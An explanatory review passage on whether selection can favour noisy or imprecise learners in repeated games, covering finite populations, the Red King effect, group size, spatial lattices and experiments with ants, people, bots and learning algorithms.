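Early on, the FMTL learner has lost some payoff by cooperating, and the selfish partner hasn't yet responded. Later, both earn more than two selfish learners would. McAvoy and colleagues calculate fitness from the payoffs players receive after a given number of revisions, not from everything they earned along the way. If early losses counted too, FMTL would probably need more than 60 revisions to take over. The noisy player in the kitchen needs much less time, gaining most of its advantage within ten rounds, because its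 colleague only has to switch between two actions, not discover a new strategy.

Neither aim was enough alone. Learners that optimized only for joint payoff kept cooperating while selfish partners defected, and learners that optimized only for fairness reached equal but low payoffs. A rule that combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as a purely selfish one.

FMTL also took over in the repeated stag hunt when learning lasted long enough, and in repeated snowdrift games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest joint payoff. Selfish learning could survive in snowdrift games in which the players do best by taking turns. Two selfish learners often reach a high joint payoff in these games, even if one of them gets most of it. Since selection depends on average payoffs and chance decides which player gets more, a fairer division gives FMTL no further advantage.

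An FMTL learner raises its partner's payoff along with its own, whereas the noisy player in the kitchen gains mostly at its colleague's expense. Both benefits depend on a partner who keeps learning.

### Noise that averages out

Under some learning rules, noise averages out. Suppose one strategy earns 0.1 more than another, but each comparison between them has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that makes one comparison picks the worse strategy 46 per cent of the time. If it averages 100 independent comparisons, the figure falls to 16 per cent, and with 1,000 it falls to less than 0.1 per cent. Under introspection dynamics, the learner would make a new error at every revision, so its accuracy would never improve.

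The stage at which the noise enters therefore matters. In stochastic fictitious play, errors in observing payoffs average out, but the noise from a low λ doesn't, because it affects the choice after the averaging. Two learners, one with each kind of noise, may look equally erratic in the first few rounds, but after a thousand only the one with a low λ may still be erratic.

A coplayer who adapts over a long period eventually faces a learner that no longer makes observation errors, so these errors can't have a lasting effect on the coplayer. If a learner bases its choices on a running total of noisy payoffs, it eventually stops using a strategy that is always worse, however large the errors are. In matching pennies, two such learners may keep changing their choices, but the average frequencies of heads and tails approach one half at any level of noise.

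A lasting effect is more plausible in games with several equilibria. In a snowdrift game, errors in the first rounds can determine which player takes which role, and the players may keep those roles long after the errors have averaged out. Imprecise observation could therefore still help a learner in such games, but only through its effect on the early rounds.

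## Population size, group size and networks

The resting point of 5.58 in the kitchen game assumes an infinite population in which learners interact in pairs and anyone can meet anyone. Real populations are finite, interactions can involve more than two individuals, and most individuals deal mainly with their neighbours. Each of these differences can change how much noise remains under selection, or whether noise helps at all.

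### Chance in finite populations

In a finite population, chance can eliminate a mutant with a higher payoff or let one with a lower payoff take over. Biologists call such random change drift. The probability that a mutant's descendants take over is its fixation probability. Traulsen and Hauert explain that the usual benchmark is a mutant that earns exactly as much as the residents, which has a fixation probability of 1/N in a population of N individuals. Selection favours a mutant if its fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

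Under the competition rule in the simulations of Couto and colleagues, a mutant that always earns Δ more than the residents has a fixation probability of

(1 − e^(−30Δ)) / (1 − e^(−30NΔ)).

In the kitchen example, a mutation that raises a learner's sensitivity from 2 to 2.05 adds about 0.0012 to its payoff. In a population of 10,000, this mutation takes over with probability 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for a neutral one, and a mutation that lowers the payoff by the same amount almost never takes over. In a population of 20, the probabilities are 6.9 per cent for the helpful mutation, 5 per cent for a neutral one and 3.5 per cent for the harmful one. Selection still favours the helpful mutation in the smaller population, but if helpful and harmful mutations arise equally often, about a third of those that take over are harmful.

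A finite population therefore wanders around its resting point. If mutations are rare, small and equally likely in both directions, the long-run probability of finding the population at a given β is proportional to

exp(30(N − 1)·S(β)),

where S(β) is the selection gradient added up (integrated) from the resting point to β. The steeper the gradient, the narrower the spread. For N = 100 the standard deviation is about 0.2 in the kitchen and about 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation, where the gradient is flatter. If selection were a tenth as strong, both would be roughly three times as large. That prisoner's dilemma also has a threshold at β = 22.4, above which selection makes learners ever sharper, so a small population could in principle drift past it and never return.

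Randomness in selection can affect a whole population's payoffs too. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) simulates repeated donation games in which helping is very costly. With 1,000 individuals, average payoffs were highest over a broad range of intermediate selection intensities. Larger populations did better, up to the largest size simulated, 100,000. Everyone in these simulations has the same selection intensity, so the result doesn't show that an individual would benefit from being noisier than the rest.

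### Gaining from other players' losses

Besides changing the role of chance, population size changes how much an individual can gain by harming its competitors. When the number of places is fixed, an individual leaves more descendants by earning more than its competitors, and it can do that by lowering their payoffs as well as by raising its own. Lowering their payoffs can be decisive in a small population but is useless in a very large one, where one individual can harm only a negligible share of its competitors.

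In the kitchen example, the noisy learner is ahead mostly because its sharp colleague is harmed. The sensitivity table for β = 2 and 16 shows the consequences in a population of N individuals where everyone plays everyone else.

A single sharp mutant among noisy residents meets only noisy players and earns 0.628. Each resident meets the mutant once and N − 2 other residents, so it earns

[0.735 + (N − 2) × 0.618] / (N − 1).

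With unrounded payoffs, the mutant earns more than this only if N is greater than 12.1, so the population must have at least 13 members. The corresponding comparison for a noisy mutant among sharp residents is between 0.735 and

[0.628 + (N − 2) × 0.727] / (N − 1),

and the noisy mutant earns more at every population size.

| Population size | Sharp mutant's lead over noisy residents | Noisy mutant's lead over sharp residents |
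|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.107 | +0.107 |
| 5 | −0.019 | +0.033 |
| 12 | −0.0001 | +0.017 |
| 13 | +0.0008 | +0.017 |
| 100 | +0.009 | +0.010 |
| Unlimited | +0.011 | +0.009 |

In a population of 12 or fewer, noisy learners outearn sharp ones in every mixture of the two. In a larger population of size N, the two types earn the same when the number of noisy learners is about 0.445N + 5.7, which is roughly 15 out of 20 or 50 out of 100. As N grows, the noisy share at this balance falls towards 45 per cent, its value in an infinite population.

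These figures compare payoffs, not fixation probabilities. To take over, a mutant's descendants have to keep doing well as they become common, and a sharp learner's advantage shrinks as other sharp learners appear. When selection is weak, a mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the weighted average of its payoff lead over all the stages of its spread is positive. The weight is N − i when there are i mutants, so early stages count more. A noisy mutant meets this condition at any population size, but a sharp mutant needs a population of at least 28, more than twice the size at which it first earns more than the residents.

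If sensitivity can take any value, population size hardly changes where evolution settles. With only two individuals, selection favours whichever earns more, which leads to a sensitivity of about 5.0, where a player cleans least relative to its coplayer. In an infinite population the sensitivity is 5.58, and populations of other sizes fall between these values. Population size matters more in the kitchen where a dirty floor is especially unpleasant (A = −0.1 and B = −0.5). Selection there normally favours more sensitive learners, but in a population of two or three, coin-tossers outearn a slightly more sensitive mutant because the mutant's extra cleaning helps its competitors more than itself.

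### The Red Queen and the Red King in finite populations

The original Red King model has two infinite populations, each with a single speed of evolution. Veller and colleagues made the populations finite and modeled the biological causes of that speed separately, finding that they have very different effects.

Each individual earns an average payoff π against the other population and has fitness 1 + wπ, where w is the strength of selection. At each step one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the same population. The offspring occasionally mutates to the other strategy. One population may evolve faster than the other because it has shorter generations, more mutations, stronger selection or more members. Stronger selection and more members also make the better strategy win more reliably.

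In the host–parasite game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all four are advantages in the long run, and all except the mutation rate are also advantages over short periods.

The mutualism is the snowdrift game from the original Red King model, except that two generous partners get k each instead of 1.5. The table shows how a population fares when it differs from the other in only one respect. The short run is 50 generations, and the long-run results are for rare mutations.

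| This population has | k = 0.5, short run | k = 0.5, long run | k = 1.5, short run | k = 1.5, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer generations | Does worse | No effect | Does better | No effect |
| Fewer mutations | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Weaker selection | Does worse | Does better | Does better | Does worse |
| Fewer members | Does worse | Does better | Does better | Does worse |

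In the short run, the populations move from their starting point to a nearby equilibrium, much as in the infinite model. In the long run they also leave equilibria, and the starting point no longer matters. They leave an equilibrium when a harmful mutant takes over one of the populations by chance, so that both are selfish or both are generous. Selection then changes one of the populations, which takes the pair either back to the same equilibrium or to the other one.

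Generation time and mutation rate cancel out over these two steps. When both populations are selfish, the one with more mutations usually gives way, to its disadvantage. But it is also usually the one that leaves an equilibrium, including the one that is worse for it. These two effects are exactly equal when the populations have the same size and strength of selection. For the same reason, the slow learner in the kitchen gains nothing in the long run.

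The efficiency of selection doesn't cancel, because it unevenly changes how likely a harmful mutant is to succeed. The following probabilities come from the standard formula for this process, applied to two populations of 50 with k = 0.5, one under weak selection (w = 0.05) and the other under strong selection (w = 0.5).

- When the weakly selected population is in the equilibrium it dislikes, its members are generous and earn 1. A selfish mutant would earn 0, and takes over with probability 0.0048.
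- When it is in the equilibrium it prefers, its members earn 2. A generous mutant would earn 0.5, a bigger loss, and takes over with probability 0.0022.
- In the strongly selected population, either kind of harmful mutant has a chance of less than one in a billion.

The weakly selected population is almost always the one to leave an equilibrium, and it leaves the one that is worse for it more than twice as easily as the one that is better. When both populations are selfish, the strongly selected one becomes generous first in 86 per cent of cases. When both are generous, it becomes selfish first in 84 per cent. Based on these figures, the two populations spend about 69 per cent of the time in the equilibrium that favours the weakly selected one. Veller and colleagues computed 68 per cent for the same case with rare mutations.

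The noisy colleague in the kitchen benefits from the same mechanism under the same condition. In the notation of the stage game, k below 1 means that B is greater than A, and noise persists in the kitchen when this holds. A value of k = 1.5 falls in the strip of snowdrift games where sensitivity rises without limit. (Veller and colleagues' exact threshold is 1/(1 + w), which is close to 1 when selection is weak.) The short-run Red King effect needs the opposite payoffs, so noisy learning resembles the long-run version much more closely.

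Small differences in efficiency have large effects. With 100 individuals in each population and k = 0.8, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 lowered the ratio of time spent in its preferred equilibrium to time spent in the other by 30 per cent. Changing mutation rates or generation times by ten orders of magnitude had a smaller effect.

For populations of 50, the long run begins only after about 1,000 to 10,000 generations, and the waiting time grows exponentially with population size and selection strength. Large populations under strong selection will in practice stay in the first equilibrium they reach, so the short-run results apply to them. Frequent mutation can weaken or reverse the long-run pattern. When k = 1.5 and one in a hundred offspring mutated, weaker selection became a slight advantage instead of a clear disadvantage.

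As with the original Red King model, these results don't show which rates would evolve. Veller and colleagues expect the rates that benefit a population to be favoured by selection within it mainly when symbionts live in many isolated groups, as on islands, and successful groups send out more migrants. In the model of Couto and colleagues, each pair of learners is effectively an isolated group, because a learner's partner adapts to that learner in particular, and only that learner gets the benefit.

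### Groups of more than two

A player makes up its coplayer's whole social environment in a pair, but only one ninth of it in a group of ten. Couto and colleagues therefore expected that the effect of one member's erratic behaviour might fade in larger groups, and they tested groups of three in three kinds of public goods game. In the linear kind, every contribution adds the same amount to the common benefit. With diminishing returns, each further contribution adds less, and in a threshold game the benefit appears only if enough members contribute. Depending on the payoffs, sensitivity again rose without limit or settled at a finite value, or the population split into players with different sensitivities.

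The shape of the benefit determines whether members respond to each other at all. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) explains that nonlinear benefits can represent diminishing returns as well as economies of scale. In both cases, the value of one contribution depends on how many others contribute. Foster and colleagues show that in the linear game, a member who contributes α loses α(1 − r/N) whatever the others do, where r is the factor that multiplies contributions and N is the number of members who share the result. One member's noise therefore doesn't influence the others' choices, regardless of group size. If r is below N, a less noisy learner contributes less often and keeps more.

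The kitchen example shows how influence fades in a nonlinear game. Suppose N colleagues share a kitchen and one cleaner is enough. Someone who cleans alone earns 0.1, someone who cleans alongside others earns 1, and someone who doesn't clean earns 1.5 if anyone else does. If nobody cleans, everyone earns nothing. With N = 2, this is the original game. The table gives one member's long-run payoff at the stated sensitivity β when all the others have β = 16.

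| Group size | Member with β = 5 | Member with β = 8 | Member with β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.33 |

A sensitivity of 5 beats one of 16 in groups of up to five but loses in groups of six or more. A sensitivity of 8 still wins in a group of ten, but its lead shrinks from 0.18 to 0.03.

Noise helps less in a large group because a sharp member rarely cleans anyway. In a pair of sharp players, each cleans alone in 45 per cent of rounds, while a player with β = 5 paired with a sharp player does so in only 29 per cent. In a group of ten sharp players, each cleans alone in less than 10 per cent of rounds. However, a noisy member still sometimes starts cleaning beside someone who is already at work, and is left with the job when the other stops. In the group of ten, this raises the share of rounds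 in which a member with β = 5 cleans alone to about 12 per cent.

Group size can also change the Red King effect by shifting the threshold at which generosity stops being advantageous. Gokhale and Traulsen found that enlarging the groups on one side is enough to do this, so that each member of one species deals with two partners while the other species still plays in pairs. Requiring a minimum number of generous individuals can also affect the outcome. In a three-player example where one species needed all three to be generous and the other needed only one, the two populations cycled from almost every starting point, and neither secured the better role.

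### Noise levels on a lattice

In the models so far, anyone can meet anyone. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, placed players on a lattice, a regular grid on which each player interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. If b is greater than 1, the game is a weak prisoner's dilemma, called weak because a player facing a defector gets zero whether it cooperates or defects.

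Players learn by imitation. A randomly chosen player compares its total payoff with a random neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's strategy. The probability of copying follows the same formula as in introspection dynamics, with 1/K in place of β. K is the player's own noise level, and a higher K makes learning noisier. With K = 0.212, a player copies a neighbour who earns one point less about 0.9 per cent of the time. The player then makes a second, independent draw with the same probability to decide whether to copy the neighbour's K, so successful players can spread their noise level as well as their strategy.

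On a square lattice, cooperators can survive at b slightly above 1 by forming clusters in which they support each other. When everyone has the same noise level K, these clusters disappear if K is too low or too high. Szabó and colleagues started with many different values of K scattered at random. As long as some of these values allowed cooperators and defectors to coexist, a single value always took over, and it was close to the one that gives the most cooperation when everyone shares it.

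Part of the explanation is that no new values of K arise, so copying can only reduce their number. Which value survives depends on payoffs. While both strategies are present, some neighbourhoods earn more than others, and players copy K mostly from those who are doing well. On a lattice, these are players with cooperative neighbours. Copies of a noise level stay close together, so a value of K that helps cooperators survive probably benefits the players who share it and spreads from their clusters.

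In the prisoner's dilemma, the surviving K was always somewhat lower than the K that produced the most cooperation, so selection doesn't simply maximise the common good. Szabó and colleagues suggest that local fluctuations may explain the difference.

Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, located the surviving value more precisely. They let two nearby values of K compete on a small lattice, typically 2,000 times, and recorded which one took over. The higher value won more often below a certain threshold, which they call K*, and the lower value won more often above it. K* didn't depend on the gap between the two values or, on large enough lattices, on lattice size. It is analogous to a convergence-stable point in adaptive dynamics.

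### Two attractors on the kagome lattice

The kagome lattice also gives each player four neighbours, but arranges them in triangles that touch at the corners, so some of them neighbour each other. Three cooperators in a triangle support one another, which lets cooperation spread even when players imitate almost without error. For moderate temptations to defect, cooperation therefore peaks twice, once near K = 0 and once at a higher noise level.

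At b = 1.1, selection on K has two corresponding attractors, at 0 and 0.212, with a boundary between them at 0.038. If all the initial values are below the boundary, K falls towards zero. If they are above it but still allow cooperators to survive, K moves to 0.212. K also moved to 0.212 when the initial values covered the whole range, so that attractor is the stronger one. Above about b = 1.18 it disappears, and selection favours the least noise available.

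Whether noise survives can depend on who is connected to whom, even when the payoffs and the number of neighbours are the same. At b = 1.1 and with rare strategy mutations, the square lattice has one favoured noise level, near 0.25. The kagome lattice has two, one close to that level and one at zero.

### When selection on noise stops

All of this requires cooperators and defectors to coexist. If every initial K is too high or too low for that, one strategy soon dies out. Everyone then earns the same payoff, 4 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect, so the probability of copying a neighbour is one half whatever K is. Noise levels still spread by copying, but at random, a process physicists call the voter model.

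In one run on the square lattice, with b = 1.05 and three values of the noise level K, cooperators died out after about 2,600 rounds, where each player had on average one chance to imitate per round. Patches of players with the same K then grew extremely slowly, and their typical size was proportional to the logarithm of time. On any finite lattice, one value of K eventually takes over, and each value's chance of doing so equals its share of the players when one of the two strategies died out. The survival of a single noise level therefore does not prove that it was useful.

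Rare strategy mutations restart selection. At b = 1.1, where cooperators can't survive on the square lattice by imitation alone, Szolnoki and colleagues let players switch strategy at random with probability 0.02. This produced a few cooperators, which were enough to make payoffs differ, and the noise level K moved to about 0.25. The process was slower when mutations were rarer.

### How far the lattice results support the pairwise theory

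Both approaches find that selection can preserve noise, but for different reasons. The lattice game with b = 1.1 has A = −0.1 and B = 0. If pairs of learners in a well-mixed population played it under introspection dynamics, the selection gradient would be

A·a·Δ(C) / (2Z),

and since A and Δ(C) are both negative at every sensitivity, it would always be positive. Sensitivity would rise without limit. The noise on the lattice must therefore come from imitation among neighbours, and not from the way a single coplayer adapts.

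In stag hunts, where b is below 1, Szolnoki and colleagues found that selection favours the lower-noise edge of the region in which both strategies coexist, where everyone ends up cooperating. They never saw the population split into noisy and sharp learners. But B is zero in all their games, so defection is never risk-dominant in their stag hunts, and the well-mixed theory predicts no split there either. It is still unknown whether a lattice would prevent a split in other stag hunts.

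Couto and colleagues regard time scale as the most important difference between their model and the lattice model. Their learners keep the same β for life, whereas on the lattice strategies and noise levels change at the same rate, so a player may give up its noise level K before it has much effect on what the player earns. In the kitchen example, the noisy player's advantage comes from lasting differences between learners, and these hardly exist on the lattice.

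When Szolnoki and colleagues slowed down one of the two processes, K* stayed the same. This makes their result more robust, but their model still differs from the well-mixed one. Even when players rarely copy a noise level, they choose whom to copy by the payoffs from a single round, whereas selection in the well-mixed model acts on the average payoff over a lifetime of learning.

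## Evidence from organisms, people and artificial learners

The case for noisy learning has rested so far on calculations and simulations. Researchers can measure how noisy or slow real learners are, and how much they differ. It is much harder to show that a learner benefits from its own noise, because this requires comparing its payoff with what a more precise learner would earn against the same partners.

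### Ants that live in plants

In the Red King model, the slower-evolving of two cooperating species often gets the larger share of the benefits. In *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, Rubin and Moreau (2016) sequenced the genomes of seven species of *Pseudomyrmex* ants to study how fast cooperating species evolve. Three of the species independently evolved to nest only in living plants, each in a different kind, and they attack anything that tries to eat their host. The other four are generalists that live in the same environments and flee from attackers, even when their own nest is at risk.

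Each of the three mutualists accumulated genetic changes faster than its closest generalist relative, both in genes and in the DNA between them. Shorter generations can't explain this, because mutualist colonies grow for several years before producing reproductive ants, much longer than generalist colonies do. Estimates of population size didn't differ consistently between the two groups either. Rubin and Moreau suggest that a mutualist has to adapt to changes in its partner as well as in its own surroundings. Acacias, for example, deter most *Pseudomyrmex* species by making nectar without sucrose, and the ants that live in them have lost the ability to digest sucrose.

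This is very weak evidence against the Red King effect, because the model concerns the relative speeds of two partners, whereas the genome study compares ants with other ants. An ant that evolves faster than its relatives could still evolve more slowly than its host plant, or it could have been the faster partner all along. Rubin and Moreau sequenced no plants and didn't measure how ants and plants divide the benefits. The model also doesn't predict that selection will slow a species down.

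The rate of genetic change is also an ambiguous measure of speed. De Oliveira, Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, compared 67 strains of a soil amoeba whose cells live alone while there is food and gather into a fruiting body when they starve. Genes active only in the social stage evolved unusually fast. The pattern didn't fit an arms race between competing cells. It fitted weak selection, since these genes lie idle for many generations at a time and harmful changes can build up in them. (De Oliveira and colleagues call this a "Red King process" too, but they mean the sleeping king in Lewis Carroll's story, not the effect in mutualisms.)

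The distinction matters because weaker selection and shorter generations have different effects on how benefits are divided in finite populations, as Veller and colleagues found. Weak selection is probably not the whole explanation in the ants. It tends to raise the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations, but that ratio was slightly lower in each mutualist than in its generalist relative (0.217 against 0.224 in one pair, for example).

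### How closely people follow payoffs

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, estimated how sensitive people are to payoffs. They had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds in groups of 16. Each student played with four neighbours on a grid and saw what each had chosen and earned. Two cooperators earned 0.30 euros each, and two defectors earned 0.10 euros each. When only one player cooperated, the defector earned 0.40 euros and the cooperator earned nothing.

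The researchers compared each student's earnings with those of the most successful neighbour who had made the other choice. They fitted the same S-shaped curve that introspection dynamics uses and found a sensitivity of 1.20 ± 0.25. If this is measured per euro, a student had a 0.77 probability of copying a neighbour who had earned one euro more, and a 0.53 probability if the neighbour had earned 10 cents more. The estimate can't be compared with the 5.58 from the kitchen game, because the payoffs have a different scale and the students were comparing themselves with others.

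A single sensitivity estimate also can't separate imprecise comparison from other kinds of error. Students whose four neighbours had all made the same choice as them had nobody different to copy, but defectors still switched 25 per cent of the time and cooperators 28 per cent (though only 45 such cases involved cooperators). These switches reflect exploration, or perhaps planning, rather than imprecise comparison. Defectors were also more reluctant to switch than cooperators. When the two groups were fitted separately, the estimated probability of switching when a neighbour had earned exactly as much was 0.53 after cooperating and 0.31 after defecting. Estimating one sensitivity from all the students' choices mixes noise with this bias.

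Choices became less noisy over the rounds. At the start, 38 per cent of them differed from what players would have chosen by copying the most successful player. By the last round, this share had fallen to about 15 per cent, according to the fitted trend.

In this game, a student gained 10 cents per neighbour by defecting, whatever the neighbour did, so it was a donation game. Noise has no strategic use in such games, according to the theory of noisy learning. The students may have brought habits from situations where noise helps, or they may have found it too much effort to be precise. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it isn't evidence that noise has ever helped anyone.

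The grid didn't help cooperators either. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined in much the same way whether players kept the same neighbours or, in a control treatment, were given new ones every round. No stable clusters of cooperators formed. Selection could preserve noise on the large simulated lattices described earlier because such clusters survived, so that mechanism may not work for people who explore this often.

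Noise can matter more in coordination games because they have several equilibria. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had 240 students play such a game for 200 rounds in populations of 20. Each student chose between actions a and b and earned more when more of the others made the same choice. One group preferred everyone to choose a, and the other preferred everyone to choose b. In the first of three versions, a member of the first group earned 0.57 if everyone chose a and 0.43 if everyone chose b, while a member of the second group earned 0.33 and 0.67, respectively.

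More than 92 per cent of choices were best replies to what the population had done in the previous round. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) found 96 per cent in a similar game on a network. People in these experiments therefore adjusted to others somewhat like sharp learners. A noisy player needs such partners, but one player in a population of 20 has little influence on the rest.

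The two experiments gave conflicting results for the remaining choices. Mäs and Nax found that people deviated less often when deviating lost them more, as a finite payoff sensitivity implies. Lim and Neary found that deviations became rarer as the best reply earned more, but that the payoff from the deviation itself made no difference. In the usual formula, both matter. Lim and Neary point out that half of Mäs and Nax's treatments had only six possible payoffs, which makes it harder to detect how deviations depend on the loss. Lim and Neary's participants, unlike Mäs and Nax's, knew the other group's payoffs and so had more reason to deviate on purpose. Some wrote afterwards that they had wanted to signal their unhappiness.

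In Lim and Neary's experiment, students who deviated from the best reply deviated again in the next round about half of the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the time after playing a best reply. Lim and Neary interpret this as a sign that the deviations were intentional, but lasting differences between people could produce the same figures. For example, if 8 per cent of people deviated at random 70 per cent of the time and everyone else did so 2 per cent of the time, people would deviate 53 per cent of the time after a deviation and 4 per cent of the time after a best reply. Mäs and Nax did find that individuals differed in how often they deviated, as selection on noise would require.

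When a was the best reply, members of the group that preferred b deviated in 18 to 35 per cent of their choices, and members of the other group in 1 to 7 per cent. People who were stuck in their worse equilibrium had more reason to protest and less to lose by it. Frequent deviators would therefore tend to earn less even if deviating sometimes helped a group escape. Comparing their earnings with those of rare deviators wouldn't show whether deviating raises earnings.

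It is also unclear how far sensitivity is a fixed trait. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, attribute nearly half of the variability in their participants' behaviour to imprecision in how they processed the game. Participants coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrower range, which fits the idea that people adapt limited mental resources to the situations they expect. If people adjust their sensitivity to the context, instead of keeping the same β for life as the model assumes, a value measured in one game may be a poor predictor of how they learn in another.

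### People against learning algorithms

Fixing one player's learning rule shows more directly who gains from whose learning. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), more than 600 people played 40 rounds against a computer that followed one of five rules. The participants knew they faced a computer but not which rule it used. Some played online for a place in a high-score table, and others played in a laboratory for money.

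The game was a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns

(108 − q − r)·q,

as long as the price stays above zero. Its best reply is (108 − r)/2, so the more one firm produces, the less the other should. The kitchen has the same structure, with high output in place of leaving the mess.

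| Situation | Person produces | Computer produces | Person earns | Computer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give best replies | 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Person stays at 54, computer gives best reply | 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Person then takes the immediate gain | 40 | 27 | 1,640 | 1,107 |
| Both produce 54 | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Against a computer that gave the best reply to the previous round, a person could keep producing 54 units until the computer cut its output to 27. The person then earned 1,458 points a round, 182 fewer than the 1,640 available by producing less. But a person who took those extra points would prompt the computer to produce more, and the two would drift back towards 36 each. Many participants learned to hold out. As in the kitchen, the stubborn player gains much less over equal play (162 points) than the other player loses (567).

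This supports the idea that a quick, short-sighted learner can lose to a partner who responds less, but it isn't evidence that noise helps. The people who exploited the short-sighted computer were planning further ahead and deliberately passed up a short-term gain, which Dürsch and colleagues call strategic teaching.

Randomness by itself didn't protect a learner. One of the rules, a form of reinforcement learning, chose its output at random, with more weight on quantities that had earned more before. People made their highest profits against this rule, although they needed a lot of luck and their results varied widely. Noise helps a player in the kitchen hold on to the better role, but nothing in this rule's randomness would keep its output high.

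Imitation was the only rule that people couldn't exploit, and the computer using it earned more on average than its human opponents. Apart from small random errors, the computer copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round. When the price is above cost, the firm with the higher output always earns more. A person who raised output to 54 would therefore soon face a rival also producing 54, and both would earn nothing. If the person then cut back to 27, the computer would earn more and keep producing 54. The rule commits the computer to high output without requiring any knowledge of demand or costs.

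When the computer imitated, though, both sides had very low profits or even losses, so beating an opponent did not guarantee earning well. If we assume an imitator stays at 54, it earns 1,458 against a best-reply learner but nothing against another imitator, while two best-reply learners earn 1,296 each. Imitators would then spread when rare and level off at about 18 per cent of a large population, much as noisy learners do in the simplest kitchen comparison.

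Strategic teaching could also remove the advantage of noisy learning. In the kitchen example, a person in the sharp colleague's place might plan ahead and give up the immediate gain from cleaning. Against a noisy colleague with β = 2, someone who never cleaned would earn 0.82 per round instead of the sharp learner's 0.63, and the noisy colleague's payoff would fall from 0.735 to about 0.05. Noise may therefore be an advantage only over partners who learn quickly but don't plan.

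### Slightly random bots in human groups

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) mixed people with simple bots that sometimes acted at random. The experiment involved 4,000 people in 230 sessions, each with a network of 20 positions. Players chose one of three colours, could change it at any time, and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group had five minutes to reach an arrangement in which no two neighbours shared a colour.

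A group can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. Two neighbours may have the same colour, but neither can change colour without creating at least as many conflicts elsewhere. Someone then has to make things temporarily worse before they can improve, much as a stag hunter may have to set out alone.

In most sessions, three bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot changed to a colour that reduced conflicts with its neighbours if it could. In some sessions, the bots instead picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. These random picks are exploration rather than low payoff sensitivity, because the bots made them regardless of how many conflicts they caused. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots were placed in positions with many neighbours, in positions with few neighbours or at random.

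| Sessions | Solved in time | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 of 30 | 232.4 seconds |
| With three well-connected bots, 10 per cent random | 17 of 20 | 103.1 seconds |

The other eight combinations of randomness and position didn't differ significantly from sessions with people only. The successful combination had a p-value of 0.015, which wouldn't pass a strict correction for nine comparisons. But a test of all the conditions together also found differences (p = 0.024), and the pattern of conflicts makes the result more believable. Among the well-connected bots, only those with 10 per cent randomness reduced both the number of conflicts and the duration of unsolvable ones. Bots with no randomness reduced the number of conflicts but made unsolvable ones last longer, while those with 30 per cent randomness shortened the unsolvable conflicts but created more conflicts overall.

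The bots with 10 per cent noise also changed how people played with each other. Well-connected people made more unexpected changes and people at the edges of the network made fewer, which made conflicts between humans easier to resolve. This happened even though people were less satisfied with their partners the noisier the bots were. A further experiment with 340 people, in which the players knew about the bots, gave similar results.

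All of this benefit went to the group. Players earned more the sooner the whole network was free of conflicts, so nobody could gain at a neighbour's expense, and the bots earned nothing. The experiment shows that a little randomness can help a group get out of a poor arrangement, but not that an individual who acts randomly would do better than the others, which is what selection would act on.

### Programs that learn fast when losing

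Researchers in artificial intelligence have long known that learning speed matters when several programs learn together. In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2001), Bowling and Veloso proposed a program that learns "quickly while losing, slowly while winning". In *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), they called this principle "Win or Learn Fast" and proved that it leads to an equilibrium in a restricted class of games when both players use it.

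Matching pennies shows how the rule works. Suppose each player keeps shifting its probability of choosing heads, in very small steps, towards whatever would earn more against the other's current probability. If both learn at constant speeds, they circle around the equilibrium of one half without ever reaching it. Under Bowling and Veloso's rule, the player who is currently losing hurries and the one who is winning lingers. With each full circle, the distance from the equilibrium is then multiplied by

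(slow rate / fast rate)².

If the fast rate is twice the slow one, the distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous size with each circle, and both players soon settle near one half.

A player can also gain from being the only one to use the rule, because it spends longer in winning positions than in losing ones. If its opponent learns at a constant rate of 0.01 and starts by choosing heads 75 per cent of the time, while the player starts at 50 per cent, the player wins about 3 pennies in total before both settle down. Changing the fast and slow rates alters how long this takes but not the total. The adjusting population that Traulsen, Röhl and Schuster studied two years later gains for the same reason.

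Bowling and Veloso designed their "Win or Learn Fast" rule, under which a program learns slowly when winning and quickly when losing, to help programs reach an equilibrium, not to help them get higher payoffs than their opponents. The rule supports the idea that learning slowly at the right times can help, but not that imprecise learning can, because a player has to judge whether it is winning.

In the 2026 stag hunt simulations of artificial learners described earlier, slow learning was beneficial only for the pair as a whole. Couto and colleagues suggest that their theory could in future be applied to reinforcement learning programs, and that such programs could adapt their learning rates to the dilemma they face.

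### What a full test would need

To test the whole claim, an experiment would need learners with lasting differences in sensitivity, a record of what each earns while its partners adapt to it, and selection on that sensitivity. None of the experiments on people or bots described above combines all three. Couto and colleagues do, but only in mathematics and simulation. The University of Amsterdam describes their result as about people who are "a bit less precise", although no people took part.

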